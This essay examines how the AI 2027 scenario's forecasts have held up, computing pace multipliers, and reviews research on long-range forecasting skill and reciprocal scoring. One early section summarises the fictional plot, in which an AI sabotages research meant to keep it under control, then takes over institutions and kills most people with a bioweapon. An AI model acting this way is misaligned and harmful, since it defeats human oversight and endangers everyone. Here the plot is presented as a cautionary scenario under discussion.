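Two of these events came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The blog Second Thoughts later quoted an admission that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared, and mistakenly treated it as a failure of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo replied that the remark was about the 2021 story.

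Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he had rewritten several drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging. He also judged the 2021 story as a whole, which is less demanding than checking each of its claims.

It is hard to tell how surprising the claims were in 2021. GPT-3 was already a year old, so anyone could have predicted larger and more expensive models by extending a trend. Expecting chatbots to become a popular product probably took more foresight. To measure the difference, a scorer would need the probabilities other forecasters gave the same claims at the time.

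### What happens in AI 2027

*AI 2027* starts in mid-2025. Its first chapters each cover a few months, and its 2027 chapters each cover one. A panel beside the text shows figures, such as computing power, that change as the reader scrolls. Kokotajlo and Lifland said when they introduced the story on a forum that they were "highly uncertain" but hoped it would resemble reality closely enough to help people prepare.

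AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026, the company makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. In early 2027, AI comes close to automating all programming, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. Each generation of AI then helps build the next, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

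Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings, depending on the vote. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, AI gradually takes over companies, government and industry, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which turns out to work.

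The writers considered the first ending more likely. Co-author Eli Lifland says in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they included the second to show which decisions mattered and to avoid seeming more confident than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending in which solving the safety problem took longer than a few months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

Lifland says the team tried to make the scenario as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They considered some details unlikely even as they wrote them. For example, he recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops.

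He also thinks they may have included too few strange events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for each month will never include it. But the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97^33, or about 63%.

### How the date compared with the authors' forecasts

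When the team began writing in early 2024, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median year for AGI. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, though Astral Codex Ten says that he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. Lifland's median for AI that is broadly better than humans was around 2031. According to AXRP, nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

The AI 2027 team kept the date in the scenario's title partly because changing it would have taken so much rewriting. The team finished its forecasts of when AI would automate programming, and what would follow, after much of the story was in place. Lifland says these forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning and influenced the story only a little.

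Lifland's forecast differs most clearly from the story on the "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder described earlier. In the trajectories that match the story, it arrives in March 2027. The team's model, with Lifland's inputs, gave December 2028. He distrusted the model and chose 2030 instead, and in August 2026 he wrote for the AI Futures Project that the later date now looked more accurate. Three months later, he expected an even more advanced AI to arrive in 2027.

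### How a pace multiplier works

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of the scenario with that of real events, which is possible because almost every event in the scenario has a date. The method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, and check whether events roughly follow it. If they do, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving relative to the scenario and adjusts her expectations to match.

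For something that has reached a level described in the story, the simplest way to calculate this pace multiplier is:

Pace multiplier = time the story takes to reach that level / time it took in reality

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a multiplier between 0.33 and 0.5, and the published figure was 0.44.

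If reality hasn't reached the predicted level, the scorer has to interpolate between two dates in the story. The team predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults described earlier, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. If the score in the story rises in a straight line, it reaches 74.5% after 2.5 / 13 of the period, which gives a multiplier of about 0.19. The multiplier therefore depends partly on the scorer's choice of curve, which readers don't see in the story.

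### The February 2026 grading

The AI Futures Project concluded that measurable progress up to the end of 2025 was about 65% as fast as in AI 2027. The table shows the main results.

| Measure | In the story | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
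| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Rises through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the team first thought it was at the start | 17% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Depends on the version of the graph | | 66% or 104% |
| Computing power | Seven predictions | Mostly as predicted | About on pace |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and most of these were roughly on pace. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average the predictions within each category first and then combine the categories, which gives a category with one or two predictions as much weight as the seven on computing power. This produced 58% to 66%, depending on the method.

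The choice matters because the other predictions did much worse. If the seven compute predictions averaged 100%, the remaining eight must have averaged about 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. The team had a sensible reason to give compute less weight, since most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and it can measure that more directly. The choice also made the team's own forecast look worse. But nobody had fixed the weights in April 2025, so a less scrupulous grader could have reported the 84% figure instead.

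Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain why scores fell short of the prediction. If a model failed 82 of the 500 problems because of the faulty tests OpenAI found, and solved the rest, it would score about 84%, just below the prediction. But the best score in mid-2025 was far below 84%, so the forecast was still too fast.

Revenue and valuation averaged 80%, according to Lifland's comments on Second Thoughts. If this was a simple average, revenue must have been at about 116%, since valuation was at 44%. Combining them hides this difference. Revenue reflects what customers pay for today's AI, whereas valuation also depends on what investors expect later.

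**Research speed-up.** The 17% is the hardest to interpret. After publishing *AI 2027*, the team learned of METR's trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. To see how this affects the score, suppose a forecaster thinks that AI makes research 1.2 times as fast in April and will make it 1.4 times as fast by December. She later revises these figures to 1.05 and 1.23. By the revised figures, the speed-up grew by 0.18, or 90% of the 0.2 she predicted. Measured from her original estimate of 1.2, it grew by only 0.03, or 15%.

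Most of the shortfall therefore came from a mistaken starting point. Kokotajlo wrote that the slope was similar to what the team had expected, but the whole line was lower. In comments on its grading, the AI Futures Project said its treatment of this measure was arguably unfair to the forecast. The project was still right to count the error, because readers in April 2025 had only the original estimate.

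This figure has also caused misunderstandings. *Second Thoughts* took it to mean that the speed-up was 17% of what the team had predicted. Lifland replied that the pace was "17% slower", which would make the multiplier 83%. But the multiplier seems to have been 17%, since 83% would hardly have needed so much explanation.

**Time horizon.** The team's published graph of METR's 80% time horizon contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace predicted by the line on that graph, and at 104% of the pace predicted by a corrected line, drawn from the model's runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The corrected line is better for testing the team's reasoning, and the published line for testing what it told people. If the team had used its newer model in April 2025, the result would have been between 66% and 104%.

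### Grading the rest of the story

The AI Futures Project judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. AI agents appeared in 2025, but few people used them for everyday errands, while coding agents spread quickly. The team estimated that the leading company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals, compared with OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months in the scenario.

Some of these successes were easy. The team admits that its description of how companies train models was already true when it published. Others depend on generous wording. The team counted warnings about biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and that many of the underlying studies tested whether models help novices.

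Another reader asked how predictions about "Agent-1", OpenBrain's model in late 2025, could be mostly right if no such model existed. On the team's original graph, Agent-1 seemed to need an 80% time horizon of a week to a month of work, far longer than the best real models had. The objection is serious because the later chapters depend on Agent-1's effect on research. The team could fairly claim that AI had become useful in the ways it described, but not that it had become as capable as Agent-1.

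Readers also noticed that real companies seemed to be releasing their best models quite soon after building them, whereas OpenBrain, the company in the story, keeps its best models to itself for months. The AI Futures Project agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this.

### From a pace to a date

In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. That period starts about 21 months after April 2025 and ends about 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, the calculation is:

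Start: 21 / 0.65 = 32 months, or December 2027

End: 33 / 0.65 = 51 months, or June 2029

The team's range of "late 2027 to mid-2029" comes from this arithmetic. The range depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged.

| Pace | Where it comes from | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | The team's headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
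| 75% | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The start moves by 11 months between the first and last rows, although every row uses the same evidence.

The team then moved the dates later, to mid-2028 to mid-2030. It expected limits on how fast companies could add computing power and researchers to slow progress until AI took over more of the research. To estimate the effect, it adjusted its model to produce the dates above without this slowdown, then added the slowdown. The correction is itself incomplete because the model leaves out AI that improves chip design, which would speed up progress.

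### The August update and the November surprise

By August 2026, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from changes in method. Lifland and colleagues removed old predictions, including those of mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench miss had been one of the worst results. They also removed late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly done well, so the removals partly offset each other. Old predictions aren't very useful for estimating the present pace, but dropping them makes the two gradings harder to compare.

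The worst miss in August was on how much the public cares about AI. The team's chosen survey showed no increase, though the team thought AI had obviously become more prominent and wondered if it had picked the wrong measure. It may have, but forecasters are more likely to look for faults in a measure after its results contradict their forecast.

The chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but the chapter for mid-2026 had not. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority, but the team saw no sign of this. OpenBrain's security is also good enough by then to keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, a standard the team doubted Anthropic or OpenAI had met. The prediction of a six-month gap between Chinese and American models was more accurate. The AI Futures Project version of the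 post estimates the actual gap at seven months, and the forum copy by Lifland and colleagues estimates it at four.

In a footnote, the team shows how it turned a pace of 75% into a date for the automated coder:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1 / 0.75) + 2025.25 ≈ 2027.6, or about August 2027

At 60%, the date would be early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast only one month earlier because of this calculation. His three other methods, based on time horizons, the speed-up of coding and company revenue, had already given similar dates. He found the agreement encouraging, though he had chosen the inputs for all three himself. The grading also did little to bring the team's forecasts closer together. Lifland and colleagues gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

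METR's November assessment of Anthropic changed the grade within three months. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress. On a logarithmic scale, that is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Using that figure, Lifland and colleagues calculated that events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Reality could be behind the scenario overall and ahead of it on this measure, because the measure tracks the pace of research rather than how far it has progressed. Still, the speed-up of research moved surprisingly far, from the weakest measure in February to five months ahead in November. Some of that change was real, but some came from replacing the team's own guess with an estimate by researchers who had inside access.

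The estimate is still open to doubt. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report was "missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions, and reports that critics question how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, whereas the AI Futures Project considered it likely. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than only a possibility.

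### Predictions for the end of 2026

In February, the AI Futures Project listed what the story implied for the end of 2026. Most of these predictions can already be compared with recent figures.

The scenario predicted that the leading company would have $55 billion in annualized revenue. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), cited unnamed sources in September for an OpenAI figure well above that. The company's valuation in the scenario was $2.5 trillion according to the grading, or $3 trillion according to a later comment by Lifland. Reuters, in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), put OpenAI's valuation at about half of either figure.

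The team also predicted that AI would make algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast as they would without it. METR's figure of 1.7 for Anthropic covers all AI progress, including progress from more computing power. If 60% to 80% of progress comes from algorithms, as Ryan Greenblatt estimates, and AI speeds up only that part, then algorithms must be improving 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast to produce an overall speed-up of 1.7 (for example, 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 = 1.72). If METR is right, the prediction has come true at Anthropic, but METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller acceleration.

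| Measure, end of 2026 | In the story | Latest figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $55 billion | Near $70 billion (September) | Reached early |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5–3 trillion | About $1.4 trillion (September) | Behind |
| Speed-up of progress on algorithms | 1.9 times | Perhaps 1.9–2.2 times (November) | Reached, if METR is right |
| 80% time horizon | About 120 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes (May) | Probably far behind |

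The February grading put the time horizon at 104% of the predicted pace, but the horizon now looks likely to fall far short of the prediction. Going from 3.1 hours in May to 120 hours by the end of December would take more than five doublings, or one about every six weeks. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach only about 12 hours. In the team's newer model, a path as fast as *AI 2027* would need a horizon of about a year of work.

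Both results can be right because the predicted line curves upwards. In the original model, exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time, had a 45% weight, and growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last had another 45%. Lifland expects the second kind because an AI that can do a hundred-year task already has most of the planning skills it needs for a five-hundred-year task. In such a model, fast and slow paths can look almost the same at first. The match in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that the horizon would follow the line through 2026.

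METR's tasks are too short to measure 120 hours, so this prediction may never be clearly settled. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers another check, using figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is widening. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

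Naam's evidence is a useful correction to benchmarks, which favour tasks with clear answers. But it may understate what AI can do, since employees might split long projects into short requests so that they can check each result. The two kinds of evidence may not conflict, because AI could double the pace of progress at a company by doing a huge number of short tasks without being able to handle a long project alone.

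### What a pace leaves out

*AI 2027* gives a single path without probabilities, so it can't be graded with the proper scoring rules described earlier. A pace multiplier of 65% shows that the scenario moved too fast, but not whether the forecast was overconfident.

Progress at 65% of the story's pace was still faster than some of its forecasters expected. The superhuman coder arrives 23 months into the story. The model's date of December 2028 was 44 months away, which corresponds to a pace of 23 / 44, or 52%. Lifland's median of 2030 was about 63 months away, or 37%. If progress continued at 65%, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028, well before his median. The 65% therefore counts as a miss for the story's timeline, but it doesn't show that Lifland expected progress to be faster than it was.

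The team's formal model provides a probability to score. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, the logarithmic penalty is more than 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusions. The model predicted too little acceleration, which is the opposite of the story's error.

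A single multiplier also makes sense only if events are following roughly the same path at a different speed. The multipliers for the 2021 story varied widely. Chip controls came after 14 months instead of about 35, a multiplier of 2.5. The multiplier was about 3 for Diplomacy and close to zero for propaganda. The average of about 1.8 does not match the pace of any of the three.

*AI 2027* has the same problem with its most important chapters. Dividing by 0.65 stretches a one-year takeoff to about 18 months, but the 2025 data don't show how long a takeoff would last. One commenter on *Second Thoughts* described the scenario as two stories, a fairly normal period until early 2027 and then an enormous leap, and argued that getting the first right doesn't support the second. The blog first claimed that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect something more complicated would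 make the same predictions until very advanced AI arrived.

Lifland disagreed. He expected plenty of evidence before then, though he thought it would need careful interpretation. *Second Thoughts* softened its claim. In the AXRP interview, he also gives a reason to treat the early pace as evidence about takeoff speed. If AI automates coding soon, doing so will have taken less computing power and fewer new algorithms than many people think, and the later steps will probably need less too. This is a good reason to expect the two speeds to be related, but it doesn't show that they would change by the same percentage.

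*Second Thoughts* also complained that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres instead of what AI does in the world. Kokotajlo answered that revenue is closely tied to real usefulness and had overtaken the scenario's figure since the grading. The blog accepted that revenue, at about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together that spring, was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but thought it was low for AI as capable as the benchmarks suggest. Both points seem right, which suggests that AI is already valuable but harder to put to work than its test scores imply.

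Another weakness is that the team graded its own forecast, especially since it had to guess some of the answers, such as the research speed-up. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more lenient. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and put reality about one month behind the scenario. Yet the best SWE-bench score was 81% at the end of the year, short of the 85% that the team had predicted for mid-year. Even a one-month delay in the first four or five months means that progress was roughly 0.8 times as fast as predicted, and at that pace 21 months of predicted progress would take 26.

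### Rival forecasts

A fairer test compares *AI 2027* with what other people predicted at the time. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, which was seven points too high, so the AI Futures Project was not alone in overestimating this. The respondents did worse than *AI 2027* on revenue. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while *AI 2027*'s figure for one leading company was only about 10% too low. These are different quantities, but the difference in error is large enough to suggest that the AI Futures Project understood the business better than most respondents did.

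FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. If the others' forecast had matched the story, FutureSearch's prediction would correspond to about 33% of the story's pace. The February estimate of 65% is roughly halfway between that and the story's own pace, and the August range of 70% to 90% is closer to the story's.

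FutureSearch may still be right. The other forecasters' dates were mostly later than the story's, so the implied pace is lower than 33%, but a sceptic doesn't have to expect slow progress at every stage. Someone who thinks AI will struggle with the last and messiest part of a programmer's job could accept everything that happened in 2025 and 2026 and still expect a long wait. Comparing early speeds is unfair to that view because its main prediction hasn't been tested yet.

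In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. That forecast can be scored when the date passes, but if powerful AI hasn't arrived, he would score only slightly better than a rival who gave it 20%. Dated predictions for the months before, which he also made, would be more useful for comparing them, provided that both had committed to the same list.

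## What can be learned before long-range forecasts resolve

Suppose Greenblatt and a rival had both forecast the same list of events for 2026, and Greenblatt had scored better. That would be evidence that he understood 2026. Whether it should also make anyone trust his dates for the 2030s depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Near-term questions give scorers a fair measure of forecasting skill.
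2. Skill lasts, so people who forecast one set of questions well tend to do well on the next.
3. The skill that near-term questions measure also governs accuracy on the distant question.

Anyone who quotes superforecasters on AGI relies on all three, usually without stating them.

### Skill over months and over decades

As calculated earlier, fairly judging which of two forecasters is more skilled can take more than a hundred independent questions, and most AI questions are not independent because their outcomes share a cause.

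Most of the evidence that forecasting skill persists comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Philip Tetlock helped lead in forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence agencies. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge than the others, were more open-minded in their thinking, and spent more time on their forecasts. If accuracy were only luck, it would not be correlated with these traits. But most of the tournament questions were about the next few months.

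Records over longer periods are scarce. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to check and others concern statistics that nobody collects reliably any more. In a 2019 review quoted by the blogger niplav, Luke Muehlhauser adds that long-range forecasters rarely stated how confident they were and had little incentive to be accurate.

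The forum post *How feasible is long-range forecasting* extends the Good Judgment Project's results to longer horizons and finds them at least compatible with accuracy falling "fairly slowly". A former prediction-market trader replied that the question has no general answer, since the Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years but nobody can predict a coin toss ten years ahead.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

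The best long-range evidence supports the trader. Tetlock collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that he could not finish scoring until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance of doing well.

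Participants counted as experts if the subject was a substantial part of their professional work, and the others were highly educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country and had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. As a result, 65% of all judgments were zero.

The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better). The last column gives the score from assigning every case the same probability, equal to how often such changes actually happened. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

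| Subject and horizon | Experts | Generalists | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell at longer horizons on both subjects, but errors about borders grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. The nuclear experts kept an advantage over the generalists across 25 years. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, compared with the generalists' 52% and 13%. They were therefore better at telling the two groups apart, rather than giving every country a higher chance. The border experts had no advantage over the generalists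 at any horizon.

These results fit the idea that skill lasts, since an early advantage persisted and no new one appeared later. But the evidence is thin, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold. Pakistan alone counts as a correct "yes" five times, because it appears in both years and at several horizons. The study's significance test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the experts' advantage.

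Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear experts did better because bomb-making rests on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has fewer durable rules about when borders move. A few questions may be enough to forecast proliferation, such as whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it feels threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. AI timelines resemble both subjects. Data centres, like weapons programmes, take years to build and outsiders can watch their progress, but a new training method or a government ban could arrive as suddenly as a secession.

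The researchers also fitted a curve to the errors and extended it to 100 years. On that curve, border forecasts would be no better than assigning 50% to every event after a little over 50 years, while the nuclear experts' forecasts would still be better than that after a century. The curve is close to guesswork because it was fitted to only three horizons, and assigning 50% to every event is an easy strategy to beat when the events are rare.

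### When the skilled forecasters agree with everyone else

In 1997, participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. That question is closer to a forecast of AGI, because it concerns a dramatic event with almost no past cases to learn from.

| Horizon | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
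| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack had taken place by 2022, so the experts scored better on the two horizons that had ended. Trusting the experts more for that reason would barely change a reader's forecast for the longer horizons, because the two groups gave nearly the same answers there.

A single event could also have changed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if someone had used a nuclear weapon by 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the others on the first two horizons. Nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the yearly risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or the risk was far smaller. AGI forecasts will be hard to judge for the same reason as long as AGI has not arrived.

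### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to find out whether short-term accuracy correlates with any particular view of the long term. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts on 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

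The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters had assigned to the actual AI results. Of the benchmarks used, MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU tests knowledge of dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
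|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake a year earlier. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts in 2021 of how well AI would do on several benchmarks by mid-2022. The forecast for MATH was about 13%, and the best model scored about 50%. Steinhardt published this result while the tournament was still running, but its participants also underestimated progress over the next three years. MATH and MMLU no longer distinguish between the leading models, so these forecasts are now useful only as history.

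The experts gave each of the four results a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so together they favour the experts' picture of AI progress by a ratio much closer to that for a single question than to the product of all four, about 65 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would be right only if the results were independent.

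The experts' advantage on AI may also come partly from a tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field. That tendency would have hurt them on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

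Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

### Near-term accuracy and views of the long term

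The Institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view of these risks that others could adopt.

It would be a mistake to conclude that near-term skill is useless for distant questions. Accuracy on 38 questions is partly luck, which hides weak relationships. Suppose that skill explains 30% of the variation in people's scores, and that the true correlation between skill and estimates of AI risk is 0.2. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would be:

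0.2 × √0.3 ≈ 0.11

With 169 people, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction, so the Institute could easily have missed this one. The accuracy scores also covered bioweapons and carbon capture, which may have little to do with judging AI.

A strong correlation would also have been hard to interpret. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so people who habitually expect little change would have scored well. The same habit would lead them to give low estimates of AI risk, so accuracy would correlate with scepticism even if these people knew nothing special about AI.

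Near-term questions also can't distinguish between people who give similar answers to them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. The researchers suggest that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when feedback is less likely to embarrass them. But anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development would forecast the same way, and near-term scores can't show which explanation is right.

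The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't, because both groups thought that outcome much more likely.

### Forecasters who predict each other

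Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, but a forecaster can learn by tomorrow whether she correctly predicted what other people think about 2100. Intersubjective scoring makes use of this by testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a version called reciprocal scoring, which works like this:

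1. The organisers choose people with excellent forecasting records and assign them at random to two separate teams.
2. Each team studies a question and predicts the median of the other team's forecasts.
3. The organisers compare each prediction with the other team's actual median and give both teams a score, often within days.

Suppose the question is whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and Team A thinks the evidence supports 30%. Team B is equally skilled and has access to the same evidence. If Team A expects Team B to study that evidence carefully and report what it concludes, Team A's best guess of Team B's median is also 30%. If Team A said 50% and Team B arrived at 30%, Team A would miss by 20 points. The same reasoning applies to Team B, so honest effort is an equilibrium, meaning that neither team can expect a better score by changing its behaviour alone.

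Reciprocal scoring, which scores each team on how closely it predicts the other's forecast, can also reward teams that do no research. If both teams expect each other to answer 50% without reading anything, each will get a perfect score by answering 50%. Both could also copy the latest figure from Metaculus. Karger and his co-authors accept that the method fails unless the organisers block such shortcuts. Randomly assigning people to teams and keeping the teams separate makes collusion harder, and it is essential that neither team knows what the other believed beforehand. This is difficult for a famous question such as the date of AGI, because everyone knows roughly what the published forecasts are.

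Even when both teams are honest, reciprocal scoring discourages them from using information that the other team lacks. Suppose a member of Team A works at an AI company and has seen an unreleased model do a month of research without human help. She may privately give AGI by 2035 a 70% chance. But Team B hasn't seen the model, so she will score best by predicting the 30% that public evidence supports. This is a serious loss for forecasts of AI timelines because companies hold much of the best evidence.

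In experiments that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2021, forecasters who tried to predict one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal forecasting, were often as accurate as those who tried to predict the events themselves. The researchers could establish this only for questions that resolved soon enough to check. They expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than direct ones as horizons lengthen, because quick feedback keeps people careful. But they present this as a projection and say nobody yet knows how fast the link between predicting other forecasters and predicting events weakens.

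The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that a group can agree and be wrong. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025. Someone who predicted that their answer would be 2% would have earned an excellent reciprocal score, while someone who answered 25% would have done badly, even though 25% was a far better forecast of the event itself (a logarithmic penalty of 1.4, against 3.9 for 2%).

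Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the tournament participants most concerned about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates of AI risk would be. This shows that they misjudged the other participants, and perhaps that they spent too much time with people who agreed with them, but it does not show that they misjudged AI.

Agreement among forecasters deserves more weight when they relied on different evidence. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock imagines a CIA director whose five advisers each say there is a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain house. If each adviser has a different source, such as satellite pictures or an informant, and they have not spoken to each other, the combined probability should be higher than 70%. Statisticians on Tetlock's team would have raised it to about 85%, an adjustment that helped them win a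 forecasting tournament but occasionally failed badly. If all five had read the same memo, the director would have only one piece of evidence. AGI forecasters mostly read the same benchmark results and the same few essays, so they are closer to the advisers who read the same memo.

Karger and colleagues call intersubjective scores a silver standard, with actual events as the gold standard. They would trust these scores only if the scores reduce random variation or bias in forecasts, or help to predict things that can be checked. As a safeguard, researchers can ask for both kinds of forecast on every long-range question and, once questions resolve, see how far the two had diverged. Some questions never resolve, such as how much a policy would have reduced the risk from AI if a government had introduced it immediately. Researchers can't make this check for those questions, so reciprocal scoring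 can show only whether careful people agree.

### How a coherent forecaster changes her mind

Scorers can also learn from how a forecaster revises her probabilities, even if the event is decades away. Since her possible future forecasts must average to her present one, she should never be able to predict the direction of her next change.

Some published forecasts have moved in one direction for a suspiciously long time. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The Metaculus date for AGI had also been getting earlier for years. If forecasters could have predicted that their next revision would be earlier too, they should have made it at once. But they may have been surprised several times, for instance by ChatGPT,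 and the surveys did not question exactly the same people each time.

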